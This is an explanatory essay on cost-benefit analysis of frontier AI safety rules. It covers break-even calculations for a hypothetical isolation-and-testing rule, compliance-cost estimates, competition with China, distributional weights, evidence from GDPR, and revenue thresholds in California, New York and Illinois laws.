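- The 2003 circular uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version had a default of 2%, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes, who reviewed the draft for the government, thought about 3% more defensible than the 1.7% it first proposed.
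- The 2003 circular focuses on effects on people in the United States and reports effects abroad separately. The 2023 version was more willing to count the whole world, which would matter a great deal for a pandemic.
- The 2023 version also allowed distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person.

Under the 2003 text, agencies should also conduct a formal analysis of probabilities when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year. In *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, Graham told senior officials that the guidelines would apply to major proposed rules from January 2004.

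The Trump administration has added a separate limit on costs. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Clark (2025) tells agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each significant new rule that imposes costs, and to offset the new costs with savings. He says that the 1993 order remains the main one, that agencies must still weigh benefits, and that the order now covers independent agencies, which Clinton had left out. So the invented rule could satisfy the 1993 order with $300 million in net benefits and still require its agency to find $500 million in savings elsewhere.

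An AI safety rule might be exempt from the limit. Clark allows an exemption for national security if the analysis shows that security is the rule's main direct benefit and OIRA agrees that further conditions are met. If Congress sets a deadline for a rule, the agency can issue it on time and find the savings afterward.

These requirements don't bind a legislature. The 1993 order governs the internal management of the executive branch and gives nobody a right to sue under it. Congress can even tell an agency to ignore the comparison of costs and benefits. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against health benefits in dollars. A bill in Congress therefore doesn't need a cost-benefit analysis, though members would be wise to ask for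 one. When an agency later writes rules under the new law, Clark wants its main analysis to use a baseline from before the law passed, so the analysis would include the costs of Congress's own choices.

Recent EPA analyses show how much an official total can leave out. In January 2026 the agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on certain health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for better methods, because the old figures had suggested too much certainty. The National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) describes the repeal of limits on power-plant pollution, for which the agency published cost savings but no dollar estimate of health effects. A reader who compares a number with a blank will probably treat the blank as zero, even though nobody claimed the health effects were zero. The benefits of AI safety rules are even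 harder to price than those of cleaner air, so an official total could easily omit them.

Filling in every number doesn't guarantee a sound answer either. The EPA estimated that ending greenhouse gas standards for vehicles would save Americans $600 billion to $790 billion. Economists writing in *Science* corrected its assumptions about fuel savings, technology prices and mileage and found a loss of $670 billion instead, according to La Nación's *Trump administration relied on flawed logic to justify scrapping vehicle emission rules*. One disputed assumption was that car buyers benefit from only 23 cents of each dollar they save on fuel. The EPA stands by its analysis. Readers can test a cost-benefit study by changing the two or three assumptions that decide its result.

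### The break-even test

With a catastrophe that has never happened, the hardest number to find is how much the rule lowers its probability. Break-even analysis, which Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) recommends for benefits that analysts cannot price, turns the problem around and asks how large the fall would have to be. A rule pays for itself if:

yearly fall in probability × loss > yearly cost

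Dividing the rule's annual cost by the loss from a disaster gives the smallest fall in the disaster's annual probability that would justify the cost. The invented rule costs $500 million a year, so for a $1 trillion disaster the probability would have to fall by 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. For a $1 billion disaster it would have to fall by 50 percentage points, which is possible only if the probability was at least 50% without the rule.

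Deaths enter the formula through the value of a statistical life, for which US transportation officials use $13.7 million in 2024 dollars. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The figure therefore measures what people would pay to avoid small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. Economists estimate it mainly from the extra wages that people accept for dangerous work.

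| Disaster | Total loss | Smallest yearly fall in probability that covers $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in damage, no deaths | $1 billion | 50 percentage points |
| $1 billion in damage, 50 deaths | $1.7 billion | 30 points |
| $10 billion in damage, 1,000 deaths | $23.7 billion | 2.1 points |
| $100 billion in damage, 10,000 deaths | $237 billion | 0.21 points |
| $1 trillion in damage, no deaths | $1 trillion | 0.05 points |
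| $1 trillion in damage, 100,000 deaths | $2.4 trillion | 0.02 points |

The disaster in the second row barely meets both usual legal minimums for a catastrophe, and it could hardly justify a rule this expensive. Supporters have to argue that much larger disasters are possible, or find a cheaper rule.

The rule also has to be able to produce the required fall in risk. If it removes 33% of the risk, as in the earlier five-link example, it can cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.05 percentage points only if that chance starts at 0.15% or more, about one in 650. If it removes only 12%, because most developers would have taken the precautions anyway, the starting chance has to be at least about one in 250. It is more useful to debate these estimates than whether AI is "dangerous."

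A single rule can prevent several kinds of harm, and the benefits of preventing each should be added together. Suppose better isolation also prevents ten ordinary break-ins a year at $10 million each. That covers $100 million of the cost. To justify the remaining $400 million, the rule would need to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.04 percentage points.

### When nobody knows the probability

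Break-even analysis works well when every plausible estimate falls on the same side of the break-even point. If a rule must lower the probability by 0.05 points to break even, and nobody thinks it could lower it by more than 0.01, the disagreement among experts doesn't matter.

Estimates for AI can be much further apart. If, for example, credible estimates of the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster run from 0.001% to 1%, and the rule removes a third of the risk, its yearly benefit is between about $3 million and $3 billion. The $500 million cost falls within that range. Averaging the estimates would give a single figure, but it would depend mostly on the highest estimate and on whether the analyst chose to include it.

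In that situation, it helps to compare rules with different costs. A $5 million reporting rule that removed even 1% of the risk would pay for itself if the yearly chance was above 0.05%. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning against basing policies on made-up extinction probabilities applies here, but it applies to opponents of a rule too. Someone who says that a $500 million rule obviously isn't worth it is also relying on an unstated low probability.

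### Extreme losses

Averages can be a poor guide when the worst outcomes are far worse than the typical ones. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a 10% chance each year, a $10 billion loss 1%, a $100 billion loss 0.1% and a $1 trillion loss 0.01%. Each contributes $100 million to the expected yearly loss, and every further step would add another $100 million. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the total would never exceed about $111 million. Statisticians call the first pattern a fat tail, and the expected loss it gives depends on the largest loss the analyst includes.

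The economist Martin Weitzman gave a more rigorous version in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He measured losses in well-being because dollar losses cannot grow forever. In the standard formulas, each further dollar lost hurts more as people approach having nothing, and this harm has no limit. People also learn about rare extremes from very few observations, which leaves the tail fat. Under these assumptions, there is no upper limit on what society should pay to avoid even a small chance of ruin. An analyst can impose a limit, for example by putting a finite value on human survival, but the recommendation may then depend more on that limit than on anything known about the climate.

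William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman's result needs both a fat enough tail and an unlimited aversion to near-zero consumption. People don't behave as if they had such an aversion, since they accept small risks of death for modest rewards. Weitzman's result is better read as a warning that cost-benefit analysis can leave out the outcomes that matter most. It doesn't prove that the risks from AI have a fat tail, and it gives no reason to think a particular rule would make the tail thinner.

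Without limits, this reasoning can justify almost anything. At $13.7 million per life, preventing the deaths of all eight billion people alive would be worth about $110 quadrillion. A rule that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth about $110 million, and nobody could check whether the rule had that effect. Counting future generations would make the figure far larger.

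Anyone who claims that a rule lowers the chance of disaster by one in a billion should explain how, because the rule might equally raise it by one in a billion, for example by pushing development toward less careful companies. The arithmetic also uses the value of a statistical life for something it wasn't designed to measure. Economists measure it from small risks, and people can't pay more than they have. At $13.7 million per life, reducing everyone's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $13,700 to each person, including children and people with no savings.

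Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, philosophers who work on catastrophic risk, argue that the case for action doesn't need such extreme reasoning. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. A policy based on the value of all future generations would require sacrifices that voters would never accept. A democracy could adopt a policy that counts only the people alive today, and Shulman and Thornley think this would reduce the risk of extinction almost as much.

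There are about 340 million Americans. By a rough calculation, lowering the chance that they all die by one in 10,000 prevents 34,000 expected deaths, a benefit worth about $466 billion. That could justify a great deal of government spending, even without counting people abroad or people not yet born.

But the calculation only works if the risk is large enough to fall by one in 10,000 and the policy would make it fall. The size of the risk depends on the same contested estimates as before. As for the policy, a stockpile of protective equipment has a fairly clear effect on a pandemic, but the effect of an AI safety plan on a loss of control is much harder to trace. Shulman and Thornley make a good case for a larger budget against catastrophes, but supporters of a particular AI rule still have to show that it deserves part of that budget.

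### How far to reduce a risk

Some laws tell companies to reduce a risk as far as possible, without mentioning cost. Others ask for a reasonable reduction. The difference shows up when a developer considers one precaution after another:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate risky tests | $10 million | $100 million |
| Add round-the-clock human monitoring | $50 million | $60 million |
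| Run every test twice in separate buildings | $200 million | $5 million |

A standard of "as far as possible" requires all three precautions. A standard based on reasonableness would require only the first two, since the third costs $40 for each dollar of harm it prevents. British safety law falls between these standards. It requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable," which courts have read to mean that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under that rule, a developer could probably still skip the third precaution, but would have to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

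Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino examine this choice in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). The European Commission's draft required companies to eliminate or reduce the risks of high-risk systems as far as possible, taking into account the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that this is unworkable if regulators read it narrowly, since a company could nearly always do one more test or remove one more feature. They prefer the European Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. They draw partly on negligence law, in which a court asks what precautions a careful person would have taken, and partly on Europe's rules for medical devices.

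A reasonableness standard risks letting companies decide for themselves what is reasonable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that such judgments involve values, so they want regulators to provide detailed guidance and the people at risk to have a real say. The final AI Act kept part of the stricter approach. Companies must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the risk that remains must be one they judge acceptable. The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk standard raises the same question of who makes the judgment.

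The advantage of a strict standard for catastrophic risks is that officials can enforce it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. It makes the most sense for a short list of proven precautions, such as disconnecting a test from the open internet if it could attack other computers. If the standard applied to every conceivable precaution, companies would have to address trivial risks with money they could have spent on serious ones.

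### Estimates of compliance costs

The most detailed American figures come from California's official assessment of proposed rules under its consumer privacy law. Rinehart (2025) analyzes these figures in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets. The rules would have required businesses to assess the risks of handling sensitive personal data and to let consumers opt out when software makes important decisions about them. California narrowed the rules before adopting them, so the figures describe the original proposal.

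The state's economists estimated that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year. At $56.40 an hour, the average wage of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768 per business. The law covers 52,326 businesses, but the economists didn't know how many would have to do the assessment, so they calculated totals for a quarter, half and all of them. These were $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and they used the average, about $207 million. Each later year would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first. For automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming and estimated a first-year cost of $835 million.

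Rinehart objects to averaging the three scenarios. He argues that if every business must comply, the estimate should count every business. He also doubts that small firms will do the work themselves at staff wages. Hiring a cybersecurity consultant at about $148 an hour would raise the cost of a risk assessment to $17,760. Both objections are reasonable, although the first depends on how many businesses the rule legally covers.

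Rinehart's ten-year totals are much less reliable. He puts the risk-assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion and the automated-decision rule at $18 billion to $28 billion, using the state's numbers and a 2% discount rate. But the state's yearly figures add up to far less. For risk assessments, $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine comes to between $460 million and $713 million after discounting. For automated decisions, the same method gives about $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion. Rinehart's totals are nine or ten times too high, which makes them unfit to cite.

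Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply. Claude and Grok put the first year of a risk assessment at 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT at 90 to 250. He takes their answers, which were mostly higher than the official estimates, as a sign that officials underestimate costs, though he admits the numbers are not definitive. The chatbots' estimates don't come from experience with compliance, and their agreement may only reflect similar training data. A survey of businesses that had done such assessments would be much better evidence.

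California's rules apply to thousands of ordinary businesses, so their cost is a poor guide to the cost of a law for a handful of frontier developers. A closer comparison is the reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. Officials expected it to cover no more than 15 companies and take 5,000 hours a year in total, which Rinehart converts to 333 hours per company. If only five companies qualified, the same total would be 1,000 hours each, close to the 1,140 that Claude estimated.

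Business groups, whose members would do the reporting, told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even if the higher figure is right for all 15 companies, the total is about $12 million a year. The rule would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster in a given year by about one in 80,000. The dispute over hours matters to the companies, but it is unlikely to determine whether the rule would be worthwhile.

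Officials make mistakes in both directions when they estimate paperwork burdens. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The office found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, estimated that the European Union's AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. It also said a small company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Much of this drew on a study for the European Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank.

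Researchers at the Brussels think tank replied that the critics had misused their numbers. The study's figure of about 17% in added costs was for a company that had none of the required safeguards, and it applied only to high-risk systems. If companies invest €100 million in AI, adding 17% to all of it costs €17 million. If only a tenth of the investment goes to high-risk systems, the cost is €1.7 million, and if the companies building those systems already do half of what the law requires, it is €850,000. The Commission had proposed the law and paid for the study, so its researchers had an interest too, but their argument on this point is right. The €400,000 figure is more useful as a warning about fixed costs, because a company has to set up a quality-management system however many products it sells.

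### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, legal scholars who study AI, argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI may soon do much of the work that these estimates price at human wages. AI systems could draft reports, check records and run tests at little cost, so a rule that would be expensive to follow today might be cheap to follow in a few years. They propose that laws include "automatability triggers," under which a duty takes effect only once AI can carry it out for less than a set price.

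If automation cut developers' compliance costs under the invented rule by 80%, from $200 million to $40 million, the rule would cost $340 million a year instead of $500 million. To justify that cost, it would have to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.034 percentage points instead of 0.05. The delays would still cost $250 million unless the tests became faster.

A developer could also use a model to write the evidence for its own safety. A law that accepts automated compliance should at least require someone outside the company to check a sample of the work. When a report takes almost no work to produce, a long and polished one is no longer a sign that anybody thought carefully about the risk.

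Triggers are a sensible way to time a duty that is mostly paperwork. They are harder to defend for precautions against catastrophe, because the danger may arrive before compliance software is available. Developers would also know better than officials how much the work costs, so they could delay the rule by reporting a high cost.

### The race with China

Opponents often say that safety rules would give China the lead in AI. They argue that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the world will get the same dangerous systems anyway, but from a rival government. If they are right, the rules would weaken security and lose much of their safety benefit.

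The problem's severity depends first on the length of the delay. If the American lead is about four months, a one-week delay uses up around 6% of it, and a three-month wait for a license would use up most of it. The invented rule and a slow licensing system should therefore be judged very differently on this point, even though opponents often use the same slogan against both.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, rejects the argument more broadly in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three promises behind it. The first is a lasting lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that a country would give up lasting safety for a temporary advantage. But a small lead is also easier to lose. His conclusion depends on whether a few months' lead lets a country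 achieve something permanent, for example by using AI to speed up its own AI research. If it does, even a short delay could do serious harm.

The second promise is faster innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Those companies are evidence that regulation can help an industry, but we can learn little from two successes about the average rule or about the companies that never started because of regulation.

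Abiri is more persuasive on the third promise, national security. Weak rules can leave a country more exposed to information warfare, biological weapons, and AI systems that nobody can control. He goes too far when he says that deregulation guarantees such a loss of control. Still, some safety rules would help in a race. Isolating a model well enough to keep it from attacking other companies also makes it harder for foreign spies to steal, and the theft of a model can erase a lead faster than a week's delay for testing would.

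The possible loss of a lead is a cost, and it goes into the break-even formula like any other. If falling behind would cost the United States $1 trillion, a rule that raised the chance of that by 0.05 percentage points a year would carry an extra cost of $500 million a year. That would double both the cost of the invented rule and the fall in catastrophic risk needed to justify it. Nobody can measure the chance of losing the race much better than the chance of a catastrophe, so critics can't dismiss one as speculation and treat the other as fact. Opponents who cite competition with China should have to say how many weeks of delay the rule would cause and what a rival could do in that time.

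## How costs and benefits fall on different groups

The hypothetical rule for isolating and testing AI models costs $500 million a year and prevents $800 million in harm, which leaves the country $300 million better off. But the costs and benefits may fall on different people. Developers pay $200 million for the extra precautions, taxpayers pay $50 million for the agency, and customers lose $250 million by waiting for new models. If the rule mostly prevents harm to large companies and their shareholders, a small business that relies on the newest models could lose money every year even though the country as a whole gains.

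### Winners who could compensate losers

Economists would usually accept this rule because it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, versions of which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Here the winners could hand over $500 million and keep $300 million.

The usual objection to the test is that the winners don't have to compensate the losers, and mostly they don't. Defenders reply that governments should choose the rules with the largest total benefit and help the losers through taxes and welfare, which is generally cheaper than distorting a safety standard. They add that people who lose from one rule may gain from the next. Those are good replies if the help arrives and the losses even out, but a legislator can't assume either. Money also can't compensate someone who has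 died, and deaths make up much of the harm in a catastrophe.

Official analyses can make it hard to see who would lose from a policy. Equitable Growth (2023), a Washington research group, cites a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food assistance. The government's analysis listed billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government, which kept the loss out of the total even though the families would have had less to live on.

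### Weighting gains and losses by income

Distributional weights are one way to put fairness into the total. An extra $100 usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the analyst multiplies each person's gain or loss by a weight:

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)ᵖ

The power p measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 suggested 1.4, with the median income as the reference. Someone with half the median income then gets a weight of 2¹·⁴, or about 2.6, and someone with twice the median income gets about 0.38. A power of zero gives everyone a weight of 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

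Weights can reverse the verdict on the invented rule. Suppose its winners and losers have these incomes:

| Group | Income compared with the reference | Gain or loss | Weight | Weighted gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of companies protected from attacks | Double | +$800 million | 0.38 | +$303 million |
| Owners of AI developers | Double | −$200 million | 0.38 | −$76 million |
| Taxpayers | Equal | −$50 million | 1 | −$50 million |
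| Customers who wait for new models | Half | −$250 million | 2.64 | −$660 million |
| **Total** | | **+$300 million** | | **−$483 million** |

If the attacks would mostly have hurt poorer people and the waiting customers were rich, the weighted total would instead be a gain of about $1.9 billion. With the incomes in the table and a power of 0.5, the weighted total would also be a gain, of about $21 million. An analyst who uses weights should therefore also publish the unweighted total and show how the weighted total changes with the power.

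For little more than a year, US agencies had official encouragement to use distributional weights. The new Circular A-4 came out in November 2023 and, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, applied to proposed rules from March 2024. It allowed agencies to use weights but did not require them. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published its first weighted analysis in 2024. A former Food and Drug Administration employee who worked on that analysis wrote Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025). The Trump administration withdrew the circular early in 2025. That April, the budget director also restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programs (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

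*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* raises a serious objection to the weights, which is that applying them to risks of death would create inequities in protection. If what people will pay for safety rises in proportion to their income, someone on half the reference income would pay half as much as the average person to avoid a given risk, and the weight of 2.64 would turn that into 1.32 times the average value. For someone on twice the reference income, the result is 0.76. The agency would then value saving the poorer person about 70% more highly than saving the richer one. It could avoid this by giving every life the same value and weighting only financial gains and losses.

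The data are a further obstacle. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) examines the modeling and data problems that the 2023 approach raised. For an AI rule, the analyst would first have to find out who ends up paying the developers' $200 million cost. If developers raise their prices, customers pay it, and nobody has good figures on the incomes of everyone who uses AI through an employer, a bank or a hospital.

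### Who pays and who gains

A table of groups is often more useful than a weighted total because it doesn't require precise incomes. An analyst can build one by listing everyone the rule could affect, comparing what happens to them with and without the rule, and working out who finally bears each cost. The analyst can then check whether the rule's text compensates any of the losers. The table below does this for a typical frontier safety rule that requires tests, audits and incident reports.

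| Group | Likely cost | Likely benefit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Tests, audits, fees and delays | Fewer accidents by rivals that damage trust in the industry, and perhaps less competition | **Partial.** The duties are in the laws. The effect on competition is an inference from other industries. |
| New entrants | Fixed costs if the rule covers them | Lighter duties if it doesn't, and published safety methods to copy | **By analogy,** from data protection law |
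| Open-weight developers | Duties that assume control over a model after release | More trust from customers if outside tests go well | **Partial.** They can't recall a published model, but nobody has measured what the rules cost them. |
| Business users | Later releases, higher prices and contract terms | Fewer break-ins, and better information about suppliers | **Partial.** The attack on Hugging Face documents the harm, but not how much a rule would reduce it. |
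| Workers | Slower access to useful tools | Protection for whistleblowers at developers, and more time to adapt to automation | **Partial.** Some laws protect whistleblowers. Effects on other jobs are guesswork. |
| The public exposed to accidents | Later access to medical and other advances | Lower risk of injury, fraud and disrupted services | **Partial.** Some of the dangers have evidence, but the reduction does not. |
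| People in other countries | Loss of access if a rule restricts exports | Safer models without paying for the regulator | **Partial.** Foreign users briefly lost access to two models in 2026. |
| Future people | Less wealth and knowledge if the rule slows progress | Lower chance of a lasting catastrophe | **Argument only** |

There is least evidence about the benefits, because a developer can record what it paid an auditor, but nobody can identify a person the audit saved. As with the EPA's missing health figures, an analyst should not treat a missing estimate as zero or replace it with whatever number makes the rule look worthwhile.

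### Whether fixed costs favor incumbents

The most common fairness complaint about AI rules is that they favor incumbents, the companies already leading the market. Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. A requirement that costs $2 million a year takes 20% of a company's revenue if it brings in $10 million, but 0.01% if it brings in $20 billion.

Fixed costs can also affect which companies stay in a market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that companies are more willing to pay the fixed costs of EU rules if they have larger revenues there. If compliance cost $2 million, a company that makes $1 million a year in profit from its European customers would leave, while one that makes $1 billion would stay and might gain the smaller company's customers.

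This argument is sound for a rule that covers both companies, but frontier rules usually don't cover both. A startup that crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may have spent around $100 million on computing, so a duty that costs $2 million to meet would add about 2% to that bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, notes that only a handful of companies have the computing resources, expertise and investors to keep working at the frontier. Those barriers would exist without any safety law, so anyone who says that a rule protects incumbents should estimate how much the rule adds to the barriers.

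Complying with a safety regulation could be expensive for a smaller developer. If the full package of isolation and testing costs $50 million a year, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue that has done none of it before would have to spend 10% of its revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same package would cost 0.25%.

### What Europe's data protection law did

The best evidence on how a technology rule affects small companies comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It restricts how organizations collect and use personal data and lets people see, correct or erase their records.

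*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by about half in the following quarters. The paper's economic model suggests that in the long run the law cut total app usage and the value consumers got from apps by about a third.

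The EU's data protection law probably kept out many apps that people would have liked. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, reports that the number of new apps fell by 47%, and the number of new apps that became successful fell by almost as much, more than 40%. However, the surviving apps became less intrusive, and the estimated loss to consumers leaves out whatever that privacy was worth to them.

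Other measures look much milder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Frey and Presidente that found a 2.1% fall in technology companies' profits. It also cites Demirer and colleagues, who found that companies stored 26% less data but their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The large drop in storage is compatible with the small rise in costs because data is a small part of most companies' costs. If data makes up 1% of a company's costs and becomes 20% more expensive, total costs rise by 0.2%.

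According to the same work, the robust finding is that small firms bore the cost and the resulting concentration helped large firms. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, reports that websites used fewer suppliers of advertising and tracking tools after the law took effect. Concentration in that market rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of companies such as Google and Facebook. The review also cites interviews with 15 British technology startups, which had often misdirected their compliance efforts. Part of the burden on small firms may therefore have come from confusion, which clearer guidance could reduce.

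Not every study fits this pattern neatly. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that small websites were vulnerable, but the effect did not rise or fall steadily with site size. The paper presents these comparisons as associations, not proof that size was the cause. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in how British apps used outside trackers. Google and Facebook continued to dominate that market, although several small, specialized trackers reached fairly high shares of it.

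The figures on apps under GDPR are a poor guide to the effects of frontier AI laws. GDPR covers almost every organization that handles Europeans' personal data, including small shops with mailing lists, while a frontier law may cover fewer than ten companies. The figures are more relevant to broad AI rules, such as California's privacy proposal, which would cover up to 52,326 businesses.

The change in websites' choice of suppliers may be more relevant. If business customers start asking AI suppliers for an independent audit, the law would favor a large developer that already has one over a startup that doesn't, even though the startup is exempt. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening.

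### Size thresholds in three states

California, New York and Illinois all try to spare small companies, with the same two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies it controls or that control it. These definitions appear in *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI legislation; the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

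| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The same facts; report within 72 hours | The same facts; report within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developers only | Publish and follow a safety plan; summarize assessments of catastrophic risk | The same | The same, with the plan due from 2028 |
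| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028, large developers only |
| Fees for the regulator | None | Large developers share the cost | Large developers share the cost |
| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has little paperwork. It must publish details such as a contact address, the model's release date and its intended uses. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident may face no fine.

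California legislators first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A later analysis by the same committee reports that they raised it to $500 million to answer opposition to the bill, and dropped a requirement for independent audits. New York then replaced its compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue threshold, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unlike California, New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities.

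These thresholds spare small startups, but also some powerful companies. A developer can raise billions from investors before its annual revenue reaches $500 million. Because the laws use the previous year's revenue, a company that grows from $100 million to $5 billion in one year can also avoid most of the duties until the following January.

California's SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation. According to CSIS, an earlier draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if that happened and propose a response, but the final law left this out. A Michigan bill would instead cover any model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had also spent over $100 million on models in the past year. That could include an efficient model such as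 DeepSeek-R1 while still exempting companies with small budgets.

Break-even analysis can test an exemption as well as a rule. If exempting 20 developers saves each $2 million a year, the total saving is $40 million a year. The expected losses exceed that saving if the exemption raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.004 percentage points, or one in 25,000. Legislators who doubt that the increase would stay below that threshold could keep the rule and help small developers pay to comply. SB 53 takes a first step toward such help by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing.

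The New York and Illinois laws charge developers "pro rata" shares of the regulator's costs, but the clauses that create these fees don't specify whether the shares depend on revenue or something else. If five developers split $5 million equally, each pays $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.005% for one earning $20 billion. If the shares were proportional to revenue, all five would pay the same percentage.

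### Developers that give their models away

An open-weight developer, which lets anyone download its model, may earn very little from it, so a revenue threshold could exempt one of the most capable models in the world. A subsidiary of a large technology company would still be covered, because the laws count the whole group's revenue.

Disclosure costs an open-weight developer about as much as it costs any other developer. Duties that apply after release are much harder to meet, because the developer can't monitor or switch off copies on other people's computers. If developers can be ordered to suspend any dangerous model, an open-weight developer can be sure of complying only by not publishing the weights.

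Much of that cost would fall on users. Suppose 10,000 small businesses each save $40,000 a year by running a free model instead of renting a closed one. Keeping free models of that quality off the market would cost these businesses $400 million a year, even if the developer lost almost nothing. But people whom a misused model could hurt would benefit from keeping it off the market, because no later law can recall it once it is released. A fair compromise would test the most capable open-weight models before release and exempt the rest, since mistakes with the most capable models would be the hardest to reverse.

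The state laws probably don't cover most startups that adapt these models. California and New York count a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois's definition makes it slightly easier to argue that these startups are covered, because it counts the original training toward an adapted model's total.

Companies that only host someone else's model are also exempt in New York, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This protects small businesses, but if a foreign developer ignores the law and a New York company hosts its model, nobody against whom the state can easily enforce the law has to publish the safety information.

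### Costs that reach small firms through contracts

An exemption in the law doesn't stop a supplier from passing on its costs. The simplest way to do that is to raise prices, and the increase should be small. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends $20 million more on safety and passes all of it on, its prices rise by 0.2%.

Contract terms could matter more. A developer that has 72 hours to report a serious incident has a good reason to require its customers to report problems to it even faster. It may also demand identity checks, records of how customers use the model, or a promise to pay for harm they cause. If complying with such terms took a small business 40 hours a year, it would cost $2,256 at $56.40 an hour, the wage used in California's estimate for its privacy rules. Across 100,000 businesses, the total would be about $226 million. The rule could then cost small firms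 more in total than it costs developers directly.

None of the three states has published figures on such costs, and the laws are too new to have produced many. A legislature could ask for a sample of suppliers' contracts from before and after the rule takes effect. It could also forbid developers to pass on duties that only they can perform, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

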